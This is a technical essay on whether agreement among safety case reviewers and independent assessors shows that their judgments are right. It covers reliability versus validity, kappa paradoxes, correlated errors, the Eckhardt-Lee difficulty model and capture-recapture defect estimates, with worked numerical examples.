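# Agreement among safety case reviewers as evidence that their judgments are right

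## What safety case reviewers judge, and why their agreement is used as evidence

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Engineers write safety cases for rail signalling, nuclear plants, military equipment and offshore oil installations, and more recently for self-driving cars. A similar document about another property, such as security, is called an assurance case. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins note in *Safety Cases* that new defence, nuclear and rail systems in Britain need a safety case before the authorities will approve them.

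Reviewers judge whether the argument in a safety case holds. Serious accidents are rare, so reviewers seldom learn whether a given verdict was right. When several of them reach the same verdict, engineers and regulators tend to take the agreement as a sign that the verdict is correct.

### A small safety case and its readers

Suppose a chemical plant installs an automatic system that closes a valve when the pressure in a vessel gets too high. The top claim of the system's safety case is that the system is acceptably safe for use on this vessel. Two sub-claims support it. The first is that the developers have identified and recorded all the hazards connected with the system, and the evidence is the hazard log, a running list of what could go wrong. The second is that the valve fails to close on fewer than one demand in a thousand, and the evidence is test records and failure data for the valve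 and the pressure sensor.

Most of the difficulty in judging a safety case lies in the reasoning that connects each claim to its support. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) calls these steps inductive, meaning that the evidence strongly supports the claim but doesn't prove it. For example, a long and careful hazard log can still omit an important hazard. *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Assessing Confidence in Safety Evidence* (Nair, Walkinshaw and colleagues, 2014) uses a hazard log as its running example. It divides confidence in the log into trustworthiness, which concerns who compiled it and with what process and tools, and appropriateness, which concerns whether a log is the right kind of evidence for the claim. Test records can be untrustworthy for mundane reasons, such as the tester having tested a different version of the system.

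The developer's engineers review the case first. An independent safety assessor (ISA) usually reads it next, and the regulator decides whether the system may operate. The ISA Working Group's *Guidance for Producing an ISA Plan for Assessing a Safety Case* (2016), which comes from a joint group of British engineering and computing societies, describes the assessor's role. The assessor independently determines whether the case shows that the system is safe, and must justify that conclusion with argument and evidence. The client may comment on the assessor's report but may not veto it or require changes.

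The assessor also decides beforehand how closely to examine the case, based on how likely it is to contain serious errors and how much harm the system could do at worst. The group warns assessors not to take the estimate of worst-case harm from the safety case itself, because a case that badly understates the risk would then get a light review, which would miss the mistake.

Reviewers accept or reject a safety case and list its flaws, such as a hazard missing from the log or a wrong gate in a fault tree (a diagram that traces how smaller failures combine into an accident). If the system has to meet IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related control systems, they may also judge whether it reaches a safety integrity level (SIL). The four SILs are bands of required reliability, each a factor of ten wide, and SIL 4 is the strictest. Some reviewers also state how confident they are.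 In the scheme that Nair and colleagues propose, an assessor can put 50% on "excellent" and 50% on "good" for a team's competence, or leave part of the 100% unassigned to show ignorance.

Reviewers are probably better at some of these tasks than others. Strigini (1996), in *Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits*, applied psychological research on expertise to safety assessment. He expected experts to be fairly reliable at finding errors in a design, because people are good at picking up cues. He thought omissions were harder to find, since a missing branch of a fault tree may give no cue at all. He had least trust in experts' ability to weigh a lot of mixed evidence, no item of which is close to conclusive, and judge that the probability of failure is below some threshold. Overall acceptance and SIL judgments depend on this last task, and it is also where agreement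 is hardest to check. A third person can check the hazard log if two reviewers report the same missing hazard, but has no comparable way to check their agreement that the probability of failure is below one in ten thousand.

### Reliability, validity and the criterion

Inter-assessor reliability is the degree to which different assessors reach the same judgment from the same material. Validity is the degree to which their judgments match the actual risk or the actual soundness of the argument. A criterion is an independent measure of the truth that could be used to check those judgments.

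Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, compare estimating risk to guessing the number of marbles in a jar, and the comparison can illustrate all of these terms. Suppose the jar holds 250 marbles and its glass is much thicker than it looks. Five people guess separately, all between 310 and 320. Their reliability is excellent, and a sixth person would probably guess in the same range. Their validity is poor, because the glass misled all five in the same direction. This is shared error, which doesn't show up as disagreement because all the assessors make it. Nobody could detect it from the guesses alone. Someone has to count the marbles, and that count is the criterion.

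Disagreement is more informative than agreement. If the five guesses had run from 40 to 2,000, most of them would have to be badly wrong whatever the jar held. Rae and Alexander call reliability a prerequisite for accuracy. They treat the spread among independent experts as the minimum uncertainty, and the actual uncertainty may be larger.

### Why the criterion is usually missing

It is hard to check whether the argument in a safety case is sound. Logic provides a test for deductive arguments, but Rushby finds no satisfactory or generally agreed method for assessing the inductive arguments in safety cases. In practice, one reviewer's finding that an argument is strong enough is therefore checked against another reviewer's finding.

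The other is the actual failure rate, which operating experience should in principle reveal. If a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). To conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate is below λ, one needs a failure-free run long enough that a system failing at rate λ would have only a 5% chance of completing it. Setting e^(−λt) equal to 0.05 gives t of about 3/λ, since the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. For a protective system that acts only when called on, like the shutdown valve, the same reasoning gives about 3/p failure-free demands, where p is the probability of failure on demand.

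| What one wants to confirm | Failure-free experience needed | Time for a single unit |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 on demand (below 1 in 10) | 30 demands | depends on the demand rate |
| SIL 4 on demand (below 1 in 10,000) | 30,000 demands | depends on the demand rate |
| SIL 1 in continuous operation (below 10⁻⁵ per hour) | 300,000 hours | 34 years |
| SIL 4 in continuous operation (below 10⁻⁸ per hour) | 300 million hours | 34,000 years |
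| Below 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 billion hours | 340,000 years |

These figures assume the least demanding end of each band and no failures during the run. A single failure raises the requirement from about 3/λ to about 4.7/λ. The hours also have to come from conditions like those of real use, and deciding whether they do is itself a matter of judgment.

SIL 1 failure rates can be demonstrated for some systems. Testing a valve on thirty demands takes a few days, and a hundred identical units in continuous use would accumulate 300,000 hours in about four months. Rae and Alexander, following an argument Thomas made in 2004, therefore go too far in holding that even SIL 1 sets failure rates too low for anyone ever to demonstrate. Their point does hold at the strictest targets for continuous operation and for systems that exist in small numbers, which include many of those whose failure would be catastrophic.

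The same numbers determine how much an assessor can learn over a career. Suppose an assessor approves fifty continuously running systems, one copy of each, believing that each fails less than once in 10⁹ hours. If every system runs for twenty years, together they accumulate just under 9 million hours. If the assessor was right, the chance of no failure at all is about 99%. If the systems are a hundred times worse than that, the chance is still about 42%. A failure-free record is therefore only 2.4 times as likely for the competent assessor as for the badly mistaken one, and it is complete only after most of the career is over. Accidents after approval sometimes provide harsher feedback, but few assessors will ever see one in a system they approved.

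Strigini lists three conditions for acquiring expertise: exposure to a large and fair sample of similar problems, exposure to their correct solutions, and evidence relevant to those solutions. To trust an expert who says a product will fail less than once in 10⁹ hours, one would want the expert to have watched several similar products achieve that rate, which nobody has had time to do. Strigini adds that it is more reasonable to trust an expert who predicts that a system will fall short, since that expert may well have seen this happen. By this argument, a panel's agreement that a system will fall short deserves more weight than its agreement that the system will meet its target. Rae and Alexander conclude that expert judgment about such low rates is in practice an endorsement of the design and the process behind it, even when the expert states it as a probability.

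There is sometimes a criterion for judging a whole body of practice. Rushby points to DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial aircraft. Modern aeroplanes are very safe, and as of 2015 investigators had traced no serious incident to faulty software, though they had traced some to faulty requirements, which the guidelines don't cover. That record is evidence for the guidelines as people have applied them to aircraft much like earlier ones. It is of little use for judging a single reviewer's verdict or a new kind of system. There is even less evidence for safety cases as a method. Habli and colleagues found very little research on whether they improve safety, and most of it rests on interviews and accounts of individual projects.

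### How agreement enters practice

Practitioners have no count to consult, so they fall back on judgment. Nair and colleagues cite a survey of the state of practice as finding both that expert judgment is the most common technique for assessing safety evidence and that checklists predominate. The two findings are compatible because someone still has to judge whether each checklist answer is good enough. Earlier interviews by Nair and colleagues suggested that experienced assessors often form an overall opinion first and give their reasons when questioned, and that the process differs substantially between experts.

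For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases. Their most common methods were review (often by peers), checklists, and "defeaters", which are explicit reasons for doubt that the author must answer. The interviewees preferred qualitative methods and had misgivings about numerical ones. The sample came from the researchers' own professional networks, so it gives little information about exact proportions, but the misgivings have some basis. Diemert and colleagues report that Graydon and Holloway tried, with little success, to reproduce the worked examples behind several published ways of calculating confidence, and that some of the results were implausible.

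Safety case review involves agreement at several points. A colleague reads the case before it leaves the developer, and the assessor brings in specialists to cover gaps in competence. The developer, the assessor and the regulator must all accept the same argument before a system enters service. When the case needs a number that nobody can measure, analysts may average several experts' answers or have the experts talk until they agree on one figure. Rae and Alexander describe a growing tendency, in both research and regulatory guidance, to use multiple expert opinions and to formalise how analysts combine them.

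Written guidance also recommends more than one reader. The ISA Working Group ranks ways of assessing each part of a safety case by rigour. For documentation, the less rigorous option is a credibility check, and the more rigorous one is a structured read-through with multiple reviewers. For calculations, the rigorous options include repeating them and using a different method. The group favours rigour because it raises the chance of detecting an error. That is a sound reason to add a second reviewer, who may catch what the first missed. The case for treating their agreement as evidence that nothing is wrong is weaker, because they would also find nothing if both had trusted the same flawed test report.

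Rae and Alexander note that people have more confidence in an analysis when it uses experts, when it uses several of them, and when it combines their views with a formal technique. They ask whether validity rises in proportion. They grant that averaging independent estimates nearly always helps, but find no evidence that more elaborate ways of combining opinions improve on the simple average, though such methods do make the result look more objective.

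### Two views of what a valid judgment is

So far validity has meant getting the risk right. On this view, which Rae and Alexander call realist, risk is a fact and a judgment of it can be wrong. An estimate can be more or less accurate and more or less certain (a narrower range is more certain). Estimates are well calibrated when the stated confidence matches how often they prove right. An estimate is right or wrong even if nobody ever learns the true value.

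Others doubt that anyone can separate objective risk from people's experience of it. On the constructivist view, a risk assessment exists to explain and communicate a decision, and it is valid if the people who made it have disclosed their reasons and justified their choices. Agreement then comes much closer to making the assessment valid, rather than only being evidence that it is. If the engineers, the regulator and the people living near a plant have all seen the reasoning and accept it, there is no further fact for the assessment to miss. A count of approvals would still not be enough, because approvals without reasons give nobody anything to accept.

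Rae and Alexander observe that hardly anyone holds either view in pure form, and they propose judging an assessment by what people use it for. An assessment that only records how a decision was made need not be accurate, but one used to decide whether to add more protection must describe the risk correctly, because a vessel can burst even after a fully open and widely accepted assessment. They see promise in a more constructivist practice. They say it fits standards that review an assessment's form and content but conflicts with regulation by specific risk targets.

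A numerical target assumes the realist view. A requirement that a shutdown valve fail on fewer than one demand in a thousand is about how the valve behaves. If the valve fails on one demand in fifty, the safety case was wrong, however many competent people signed it and however clearly they gave their reasons. The reviewers' agreement can therefore count only as evidence about the valve, and the strength of that evidence depends on how likely they would have been to agree if the valve failed that often.

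## What agreement and disagreement imply about error

Suppose two assessors each judge the same hundred safety cases sound or unsound, and every case really is one or the other. They disagree on five. Exactly one assessor is wrong on each of those five, so they make five errors between them on those cases. On each of the other 95, the assessors are either both right or both wrong, and the verdicts don't show which.

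### The bound from disagreement

Let d be the share of cases on which the two assessors differ, and b the share on which both are wrong. The assessors make one error between them on each case where they differ and two on each case where both are wrong, so their average error rate is d/2 + b. Nobody can observe b, which could be anything from 0 to 1 − d, so the average error rate lies between d/2 and 1 − d/2. That range is 2.5% to 97.5% when d is 5%, and 0 to 100% when the assessors agree on every case.

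*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) starts from the fact that disagreement proves two experts can't both be entirely correct, while complete agreement rules out nothing. The paper uses this to build alarms for language models that grade the output of other models. The user sets a minimum accuracy, and the alarm goes off if no possible set of right answers would let every grader reach it. The same reasoning applies to safety assessors. Two assessors who each err on at most 5% of cases can differ on at most 10%. If their verdicts differ on 12%, a regulator knows that at least one of them misses the standard, without knowing the right answer to any case. If the verdicts differ on 3%, the regulator can't tell from this whether they meet the standard.

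With more than two possible verdicts, the average error rate is still at least d/2, but it can reach 100% at any level of disagreement, because two assessors can disagree and both be wrong. For example, one may say SIL 2 and the other SIL 3 when the system is really SIL 1. *How many classifiers do we need?* (2024), a paper on combining the votes of classifiers (programs that sort items into categories), includes a separate term for such cases in its breakdown of the disagreement rate.

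These inferences about error assume that a right verdict exists. Corrada-Emmanuel cites over 5,000 human judgments about which of two chatbot answers was better, in which the judges agreed about 80% of the time. If each pair has a right verdict, the judges were wrong at least 10% of the time on average. But some pairs quite possibly have none, and disagreement about those needn't involve any error. A shutdown valve does have an actual failure rate, so if assessors disagree about whether it meets its target, at least one of them is wrong.

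### What it takes to read agreement as accuracy

People who find 95% agreement between two assessors reassuring are assuming that the assessors do better than chance and make their mistakes independently. If both assessors have the same error rate e and err independently, they disagree on a share 2e(1 − e) of cases. Setting this equal to 5% gives an error rate of 2.6% (or 97.4%, which the first assumption rules out). The verdicts themselves don't support either assumption.

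With three assessors whose errors are independent, one could work out each assessor's accuracy from their agreement rates, without an answer key. *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents* (2023) recounts how Platanios and colleagues wrote the agreement rate of two classifiers in terms of their two error rates and the rate at which both err. Three classifiers give three agreement rates, and if their errors are independent, the only unknowns are their three error rates. The NTQR paper objects that the solution for independent errors is wrong, and points out that it can yield irrational numbers, whereas an error rate on a finite test is always a ratio of whole numbers. That seems a weak complaint if one only wants an estimate of long-run accuracy. A more practical problem with the formula is that assessors can work entirely separately and still make correlated errors.

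Suppose two assessors review 1,000 safety cases, of which 900 are sound and 100 unsound. Both accept all the sound cases, and each misses half of the unsound ones, independently of the other. Both then accept 25 of the unsound cases, both reject 25, and they differ on 50. Their verdicts differ on 5% of cases, just as before, but each has an error rate of 5%, about twice what the formula gives. Across all 1,000 cases, their errors are correlated because both assessors are lenient and err only on the unsound ones. Although they agree on 95% of cases, each has a 50% chance of accepting an unsound case.

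Of the 950 cases that one assessor accepts, 900 (94.7%) are sound. Of the 925 that both accept, 97.3% are sound, so the second assessor's acceptance still adds some evidence that a case is sound. If the second assessor had missed exactly the same 50 flaws as the first, the two would have agreed on every case, but the figure would have stayed at 94.7%.

### Kappa and its trouble with rare rejections

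Raw agreement is easy to achieve when nearly all cases get the same verdict. Two people who accept 95% of cases at random, without reading them, will agree about 90% of the time. Kappa is meant to correct for this. It is the agreement observed minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by the largest value that this difference could have:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if each assessor kept their own acceptance rate but gave verdicts at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

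Suppose two assessors review 100 cases. They both accept 90, and each rejects 5 that the other accepts, so their observed agreement is 0.90. Each accepts 95% of the cases, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905. Kappa is −0.005/0.095, or about −0.05, which is slightly worse than chance. If they had instead both accepted 45 cases and both rejected 45, with the same 10 disagreements, observed agreement would still be 0.90, but kappa would be 0.80.

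| Cases reviewed | Both accept | Verdicts differ | Both reject | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all accepted | 90 | 10 | 0 | 90% | −0.05 |
| Evenly mixed | 45 | 10 | 45 | 90% | 0.80 |

The disagreement rate is 10% in both rows of the table, so the average error rate lies between 5% and 95% in both. Gwet (2021), in *Handbook of Inter-Rater Reliability*, lists kappa's dependence on prevalence (how common each verdict is) among its "paradoxes" and reviews other coefficients that define chance agreement differently. For the hundred pairs of verdicts in the first row, kappa indicates worse-than-chance agreement, while the G-index of 0.80 and Gwet's AC1 of 0.89 indicate very good agreement.

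Safety review usually looks like the first row, since developers don't often submit a case they expect to fail. Kappa is arguably the more useful number there, because it reflects the lack of any rejections in common between the two assessors. But with so few rejections it is very unstable. If the assessors had rejected one case in common, and each had still rejected the same number overall, kappa would have been 0.16.

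No correction for chance agreement accounts for errors that assessors share. In the example of the 1,000 cases, where each assessor independently misses half of the unsound ones, kappa is 0.47. If both assessors miss the same 50 unsound cases, kappa rises to 1. Each assessor is as accurate as before, but together they now catch 50 of the 100 unsound cases instead of 75.

### Numerical judgments and the reliability ceiling

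Assessors estimating a failure rate almost never give exactly the same number, so counting matches is useless. The usual measure of reliability for numerical ratings is the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance in ratings that comes from differences between cases rather than between assessors judging the same case.

Failure rates can be written as powers of ten, so that −3 means one failure in a thousand demands. Suppose the true rates of a group of systems have a standard deviation of 1 on this scale, and each assessor adds an independent error, also with a standard deviation of 1. Half of the variance in the ratings then comes from the systems, so the intraclass correlation is 0.5. If the same assessors rate a more varied group, with a standard deviation of 3, the correlation rises to 0.9, although their errors are as large as before. The intraclass correlation therefore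 depends on the mix of cases, as kappa does.

Test theory, which psychologists developed for exams and questionnaires, connects this kind of reliability to validity, the correlation between a rating and the truth. Each rating is T + E, where T is the average rating that interchangeable assessors would give and E is the individual assessor's error. Reliability is the variance of T divided by the variance of the whole rating. If E is uncorrelated with the truth, it only dilutes the correlation between T and the truth, so validity equals that correlation multiplied by the square root of the reliability. Since no correlation can exceed 1, validity can't exceed the square root of reliability. Assessors with a reliability of 0.49 can have a validity of at most 0.70.

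Validity may be far below this ceiling, because T is what assessors of this kind tend to say, which may have little to do with the truth. Validity here is also a correlation, so assessors who all underestimated every failure rate by a factor of ten could still have perfect validity.

The derivation assumes that the assessors are interchangeable and that their errors are independent of one another and of the truth. If these assumptions are wrong, assessors can be more accurate than the ceiling allows. Suppose a system's risk is the sum of two unrelated and equally variable parts, one from the software and one from the operators. One assessor judges the software perfectly and ignores the operators, and the other does the reverse. Their ratings are uncorrelated, so the ceiling would put their validity at zero. Yet each assessor's ratings correlate 0.71 with the total risk, and the sum of their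 ratings equals it. Without the assumption of interchangeability, the validity of two equally valid assessors whose ratings correlate r is at most the square root of (1 + r)/2. With r at 0.49, this limit is 0.86 rather than 0.70. Safety panels often bring in specialists because they know different things, so I would trust the looser limit more there.

Rae and Alexander treat reliability as a ceiling on accuracy when they discuss Rowe and Wright's review of eight studies comparing expert and lay judgments of risk. None of the studies measured accuracy, but the experts in them disagreed with one another, and Rae and Alexander take that as a strong sign that the experts weren't accurate. That is a fair conclusion about individual experts, but the average of a panel can be much more accurate than its members, even when they agree poorly, if their errors are independent. In that case, the average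 of ten assessors who each have a reliability of 0.49 has a reliability of 0.91, which puts the ceiling on its accuracy at 0.95.

### Averaging when the errors are correlated

Suppose ten assessors each estimate a system's failure rate as a power of ten. Their errors each have a standard deviation of 1, so an estimate is typically off by about a factor of ten. The errors of any two assessors correlate 0.8, perhaps because everyone read the same test report. One can split each error into a part that all ten share, with a variance of 0.8, and a part specific to the assessor, with a variance of 0.2.

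The shared part moves all ten estimates together, so the spread between them comes only from the individual parts and has a standard deviation of about 0.45 (the square root of 0.2). Averaging cuts the individual variance to a tenth, 0.02, but leaves the shared variance at 0.8. The error of the mean therefore has a standard deviation of about 0.91 (the square root of 0.82), only slightly below the 1.0 for a single assessor.

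An analyst who sees only the estimates would divide their spread of 0.45 by the square root of ten and report a standard error of 0.14. If the mean estimate were 3 failures in 10,000 demands, the usual 95% interval would run from about 1.6 to 5.7 in 10,000, entirely within SIL 3. With the actual error of 0.91, the interval runs from about 5 in a million, which is better than SIL 4 requires, to nearly 2 in 100, which is only SIL 1.

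The next table repeats the calculation for other correlations, again with ten assessors whose individual errors have a standard deviation of 1. The last column gives the number of independent assessors whose average would be equally accurate.

| Correlation between errors | Visible spread | Error of the mean | Equivalent independent assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 1.8 |
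| 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.91 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1 |

As the correlation goes up, the estimates draw closer together and their mean becomes less accurate. This holds only because the table keeps each assessor's accuracy fixed. In practice, a tight cluster may mean either that the assessors are all very good or that they share a large error, and the estimates alone don't show which. Adding assessors doesn't help much. At a correlation of 0.8, a hundred assessors would bring the error of the mean down from 0.91 to 0.90.

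Shared error also inflates the intraclass correlation, because an error that every assessor makes about a system is indistinguishable from a real feature of that system. If the true rates and the errors each have a standard deviation of 1, and the errors correlate 0.8 within each case, the intraclass correlation is 0.9. But a single assessor's estimates correlate only 0.71 with the true rates, and the mean of ten assessors' estimates correlates only 0.74.

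Analysts cannot observe the assessors' errors, so they have to judge how correlated those errors are from how the assessors reached their estimates. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* models the correlation between two judges' estimates as a function of features of the decision situation, and examines trade-offs such as adding judges versus adding informational cues. If ten assessors' errors have a correlation of 0.8 because they all relied on one test report, an eleventh assessor would add almost nothing, and the money would be better spent on a second test.

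Averaging works when the estimates bracket the truth, meaning that they fall on both sides of it. If the true failure rate is 10⁻³ and two assessors say 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴, each is off by a factor of ten, and the average of their exponents is exactly right. If they say 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵, they miss by one and two powers of ten, and the average misses by one and a half, which is no better on average than picking one of the two at random. If errors are normally distributed and unbiased, two independent assessors bracket the truth half the time. At a correlation of 0.8 they do so about 20% of the time, and two assessors who give the same wrong number never do.

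These figures also assume that very large errors are rare. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, compared a large set of expert forecasts with what actually happened and found the errors to be very fat-tailed, meaning that extreme misses are far more common than under a normal distribution. His simulations show that averages of such numbers may never converge, because new outliers keep shifting them. Averaging the powers of ten instead of the raw rates reduces this problem. If nine assessors say 10⁻⁵ and one says 10⁻², the plain average is about 10⁻³, almost entirely because of the one high estimate, while averaging the exponents gives about 2 × 10⁻⁵. The second answer isn't obviously better, since the tenth assessor may be the only one who noticed a flaw.

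### Do experts have to agree?

The psychologist Hillel Einhorn argued in 1974 that agreement with other experts is necessary for expertise, because people who measure the same thing well should get matching results. He found that the judgments of three medical pathologists correlated only 0.55 on average. Under the assumptions of test theory, this would cap the validity of each pathologist's judgments at 0.74. The psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau rejected Einhorn's condition in "The Vice of Consensus and the Virtue of Consistency", mainly because people can agree on poor answers. Shanteau observes in a separate chapter that decision researchers are often perplexed when experts disagree, although older writers regarded disagreement as a normal and even necessary part of scholarship.

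Einhorn claimed that agreement is necessary for good judgment, not that it is sufficient, so the fact that people can agree on poor answers doesn't refute him. For yes-or-no verdicts with a right answer, a version of his condition can be proved. If two assessors are each right at least 95% of the time, they must agree at least 90% of the time. A claim that every reviewer in a group is that accurate is therefore false if any two of them agree less often.

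The condition can fail when applied to an individual reviewer. Suppose ten reviewers examine a series of fault trees with missing branches, and nine usually overlook the gaps while the tenth usually finds them. Scoring reviewers by their agreement with the others would rank the best one last. Disagreement in a group proves that not everyone in it is an expert, but it doesn't identify the weak members, and majority opinion is a poor way to identify them when the common mistake is to miss something. The software and operator specialists are another counterexample, since each knows half the answer perfectly and their ratings don't correlate at all.

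*Empirical assessment of expertise* (Weiss and Shanteau, 2003) proposes the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau (CWS) index, which assesses one judge at a time. The index is the ratio of discrimination (responding differently to different cases) to consistency (responding similarly to similar ones), both of which Weiss and Shanteau consider necessary for expertise. A high score goes to a judge whose ratings vary a lot between cases and little when the same case is repeated. In the two studies the paper reports, the index distinguished experts from non-experts.

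The CWS index did less well on judgments of risk. In *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins asked qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students to rate the risk in a set of weather scenarios. CWS scores didn't differ significantly between the three groups and were unrelated to flight experience. The index may be at fault, or flying experience may not teach people to judge weather risk. Without a criterion for correct ratings, it's hard to say which.

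Consistency, like agreement, doesn't show that judgments are right. The d/2 bound also applies to one assessor who judges the same cases twice. An assessor who reverses 10% of their verdicts on the second reading must have been wrong at least 5% of the time on average across the two readings, but one who reverses none could still be wrong every time. A reviewer who rated safety cases purely by page count would earn an excellent CWS score, because they would discriminate sharply between cases and give the same answer at every reading.

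Still, the index could in principle identify the lone reviewer who keeps finding missing branches, which a comparison with colleagues would not. But it requires repeat judgments from someone who doesn't remember the first round, and an assessor who has spent weeks on a safety case will remember the verdict. A regulator could realistically collect such judgments only on small pieces of a case, such as single fault trees mixed in with many others.

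## Why independent reviewers can miss the same flaw

The ten assessors made correlated errors because they all relied on one test report. Reviewers who have never met and share only the safety case can also make correlated errors, because some flaws are hard for everyone to see.

Software engineers worked this out first, in N-version programming, where several teams write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority's output. Advocates expected the versions to fail independently, much as separate hardware components do when they wear out. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that this expectation rests on strong assumptions.

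### The difficulty model

Eckhardt and Lee imagine a large population of programmers, any of whom might have written the program. For each input x, they define θ(x) as the share of that population whose version would get x wrong. Later work, such as *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, calls this the difficulty of the input. Hiring teams that work separately is then like drawing versions at random from the population. On an input of difficulty θ, two such versions both fail with probability θ². Across all inputs, the chance that both fail is the average of θ², which always equals

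P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

Separately developed versions of a program fail independently only if every input is equally difficult. Any variation in difficulty makes joint failures more common, even when failures are rare. Eckhardt and Lee had no data on difficulty, so they made up a distribution they considered reasonable, in which no version fails on about 99% of inputs and 10% of versions fail on the hardest inputs. The average version fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. Under this distribution, it would take seventeen versions to bring the chance of a majority failing below one in a billion, while five would be enough if failures were independent.

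The same argument applies to reviewers, with flaws in place of inputs. Suppose half of the flaws in safety cases are easy to find, such as a wrong gate in a fault tree, and each reviewer misses an easy flaw with probability 0.1. The other half are hard, such as a missing branch, and each reviewer misses a hard flaw with probability 0.7. A reviewer then misses 40% of flaws on average. Three reviewers working separately all miss an easy flaw 0.1% of the time and a hard one 34.3% of the time, which averages 17.2%. If one reviewer's miss did not make the others more likely to miss the same flaw, the average would be 0.4³ = 6.4%.

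The reviewers don't influence one another, but a flaw that the first reviewer misses is more likely to be hard than a typical flaw. Out of 50 easy and 50 hard flaws, the first reviewer misses 5 easy and 35 hard ones. Because most of these 40 are hard, the second reviewer misses 62.5% of them, and the third misses 68.8% of those that got past both. The same thing happens if the developer corrects the first reviewer's findings before the second starts, since the same 40 flaws remain.

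Majority voting can make a panel less reliable than a single reviewer. Eckhardt and Lee found that adding software versions to a majority vote can reduce reliability when more than half of the programmers' versions fail on some inputs. In the example, at least two of the three reviewers miss a hard flaw 78.4% of the time and an easy one 2.8% of the time. The average is 40.6%, slightly worse than a single reviewer. A panel should therefore make the developer answer every objection, even if only one reviewer raises it.

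This assumes that the reviewers come from the same population. Suppose a second kind of reviewer finds the missing branches easy and the wrong gates hard, with the two probabilities swapped. This reviewer also misses 40% of flaws. But if one reviewer of each kind checks the case, both will miss a given flaw only 0.1 × 0.7 = 7% of the time, compared with 25% for two reviewers of the same kind and 16% if their misses were independent.

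### What unanimous acceptance is worth

Suppose that 90% of submitted safety cases are sound, that each of the others contains one flaw, equally likely to be easy or hard, and that a reviewer accepts a sound case 95% of the time. Out of 1,000 cases, one reviewer accepts 855 sound ones and 40 flawed ones, so an accepted case has a 4.5% chance of being flawed. Three reviewers all accept about 772 sound cases and 17 flawed ones, so a case that all three accept has a 2.2% chance of being flawed. If their misses were independent, that chance would be 0.8%.

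| Reviewers who all accept | Chance of a flaw, difficulty varies | Chance of a flaw if misses were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| 2 | 3.0% | 1.9% |
| 3 | 2.2% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 0.15% |

Unanimity is still useful evidence here, since the chance of a flaw is about half as high after three acceptances as after one. How useful it is depends on the hardest flaws. If 40% of flaws were invisible to every reviewer and the other 60% were obvious to all, each reviewer would still miss 40% on average, but the chance of a flaw after three acceptances would be 4.9%. That is a little higher than after one acceptance, because reviewers occasionally reject sound cases but never reject cases with an invisible flaw.

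A remaining doubt of 2.2% can matter a great deal when the target is a very low failure rate. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) examines engineers' informal argument that an expert who is 99% confident that a system fails on fewer than 1 in 100,000 demands can be certain that it fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000. The expert's confidence leaves a 1% chance that the failure rate is higher. In the worst case, the system would then fail on every demand, which makes the probability of failure on the next demand about 1 in 100. If a sound case means at most 1 failure in 1,000 demands, the same reasoning gives a worst-case probability of about 2.3 in 100 after all three reviewers accept the case, which is only SIL 1. Bishop and colleagues call this kind of conservatism "very unforgiving" until the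 system has built up a long record without failures.

### Estimating what everyone missed

If two reviewers list flaws separately, the overlap between their lists seems to offer a way to estimate how many flaws both have missed. Biologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then fish again. If a quarter of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about a quarter of the fish in the lake. Software engineers have applied the method to inspections since the early 1990s. The first reviewer's list corresponds to the marked fish, and the estimated total number of flaws is the product of the lengths of the two lists divided by the number of flaws on both.

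Suppose a large safety case contains 100 flaws, half easy and half hard as before. Each reviewer finds 45 of the easy flaws and 15 of the hard ones, or 60 in all. On average, 40.5 easy flaws and 4.5 hard ones are on both lists, for a total of 45. The estimated total number of flaws is therefore 60 × 60 / 45 = 80. Together the reviewers have found 75, so the estimate implies that 5 remain, but 25 do. The estimate is too low because the first reviewer's list is mostly easy flaws, so the second reviewer found 75% of that list but only 60% of all the flaws.

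The next table compares this pair with two others. In every pair, each reviewer finds 60 of the 100 flaws.

| Pair of reviewers | Flaws on both lists | Found in total | Estimated total | Seem to remain | Really remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same strengths | 45 | 75 | 80 | 5 | 25 |
| Independent misses | 36 | 84 | 100 | 16 | 16 |
| Opposite strengths | 27 | 93 | 133 | 40 | 7 |

The pair of reviewers whose findings overlap most leaves the most flaws undiscovered, yet gives the most reassuring estimate of how many remain. A manager who stopped reviewing because of high overlap would stop too early with this pair and keep going with the pair that found the most flaws.

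Estimates from inspections of real software documents have mostly been too low, which makes the documents look better than they are. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El Emam, Freimut and colleagues, 2000) tested a range of estimators on inspection data for which the actual number of defects was known. With few inspectors, no estimator was accurate enough, and some underestimated substantially. Briand and colleagues recommended a model that lets defects differ in how easy they are to find, and a "jackknife" estimator, which adds a correction based on how many defects only one inspector found. In the example with 100 flaws, the simplest jackknife adds half of the 30 flaws that are on only one list to the 75 found, giving 90. That is closer than 80 but still too low. Petersson, Thelin, Runeson and colleagues (2004) reviewed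 about ten years of this research and also reported that most estimators tend to underestimate.

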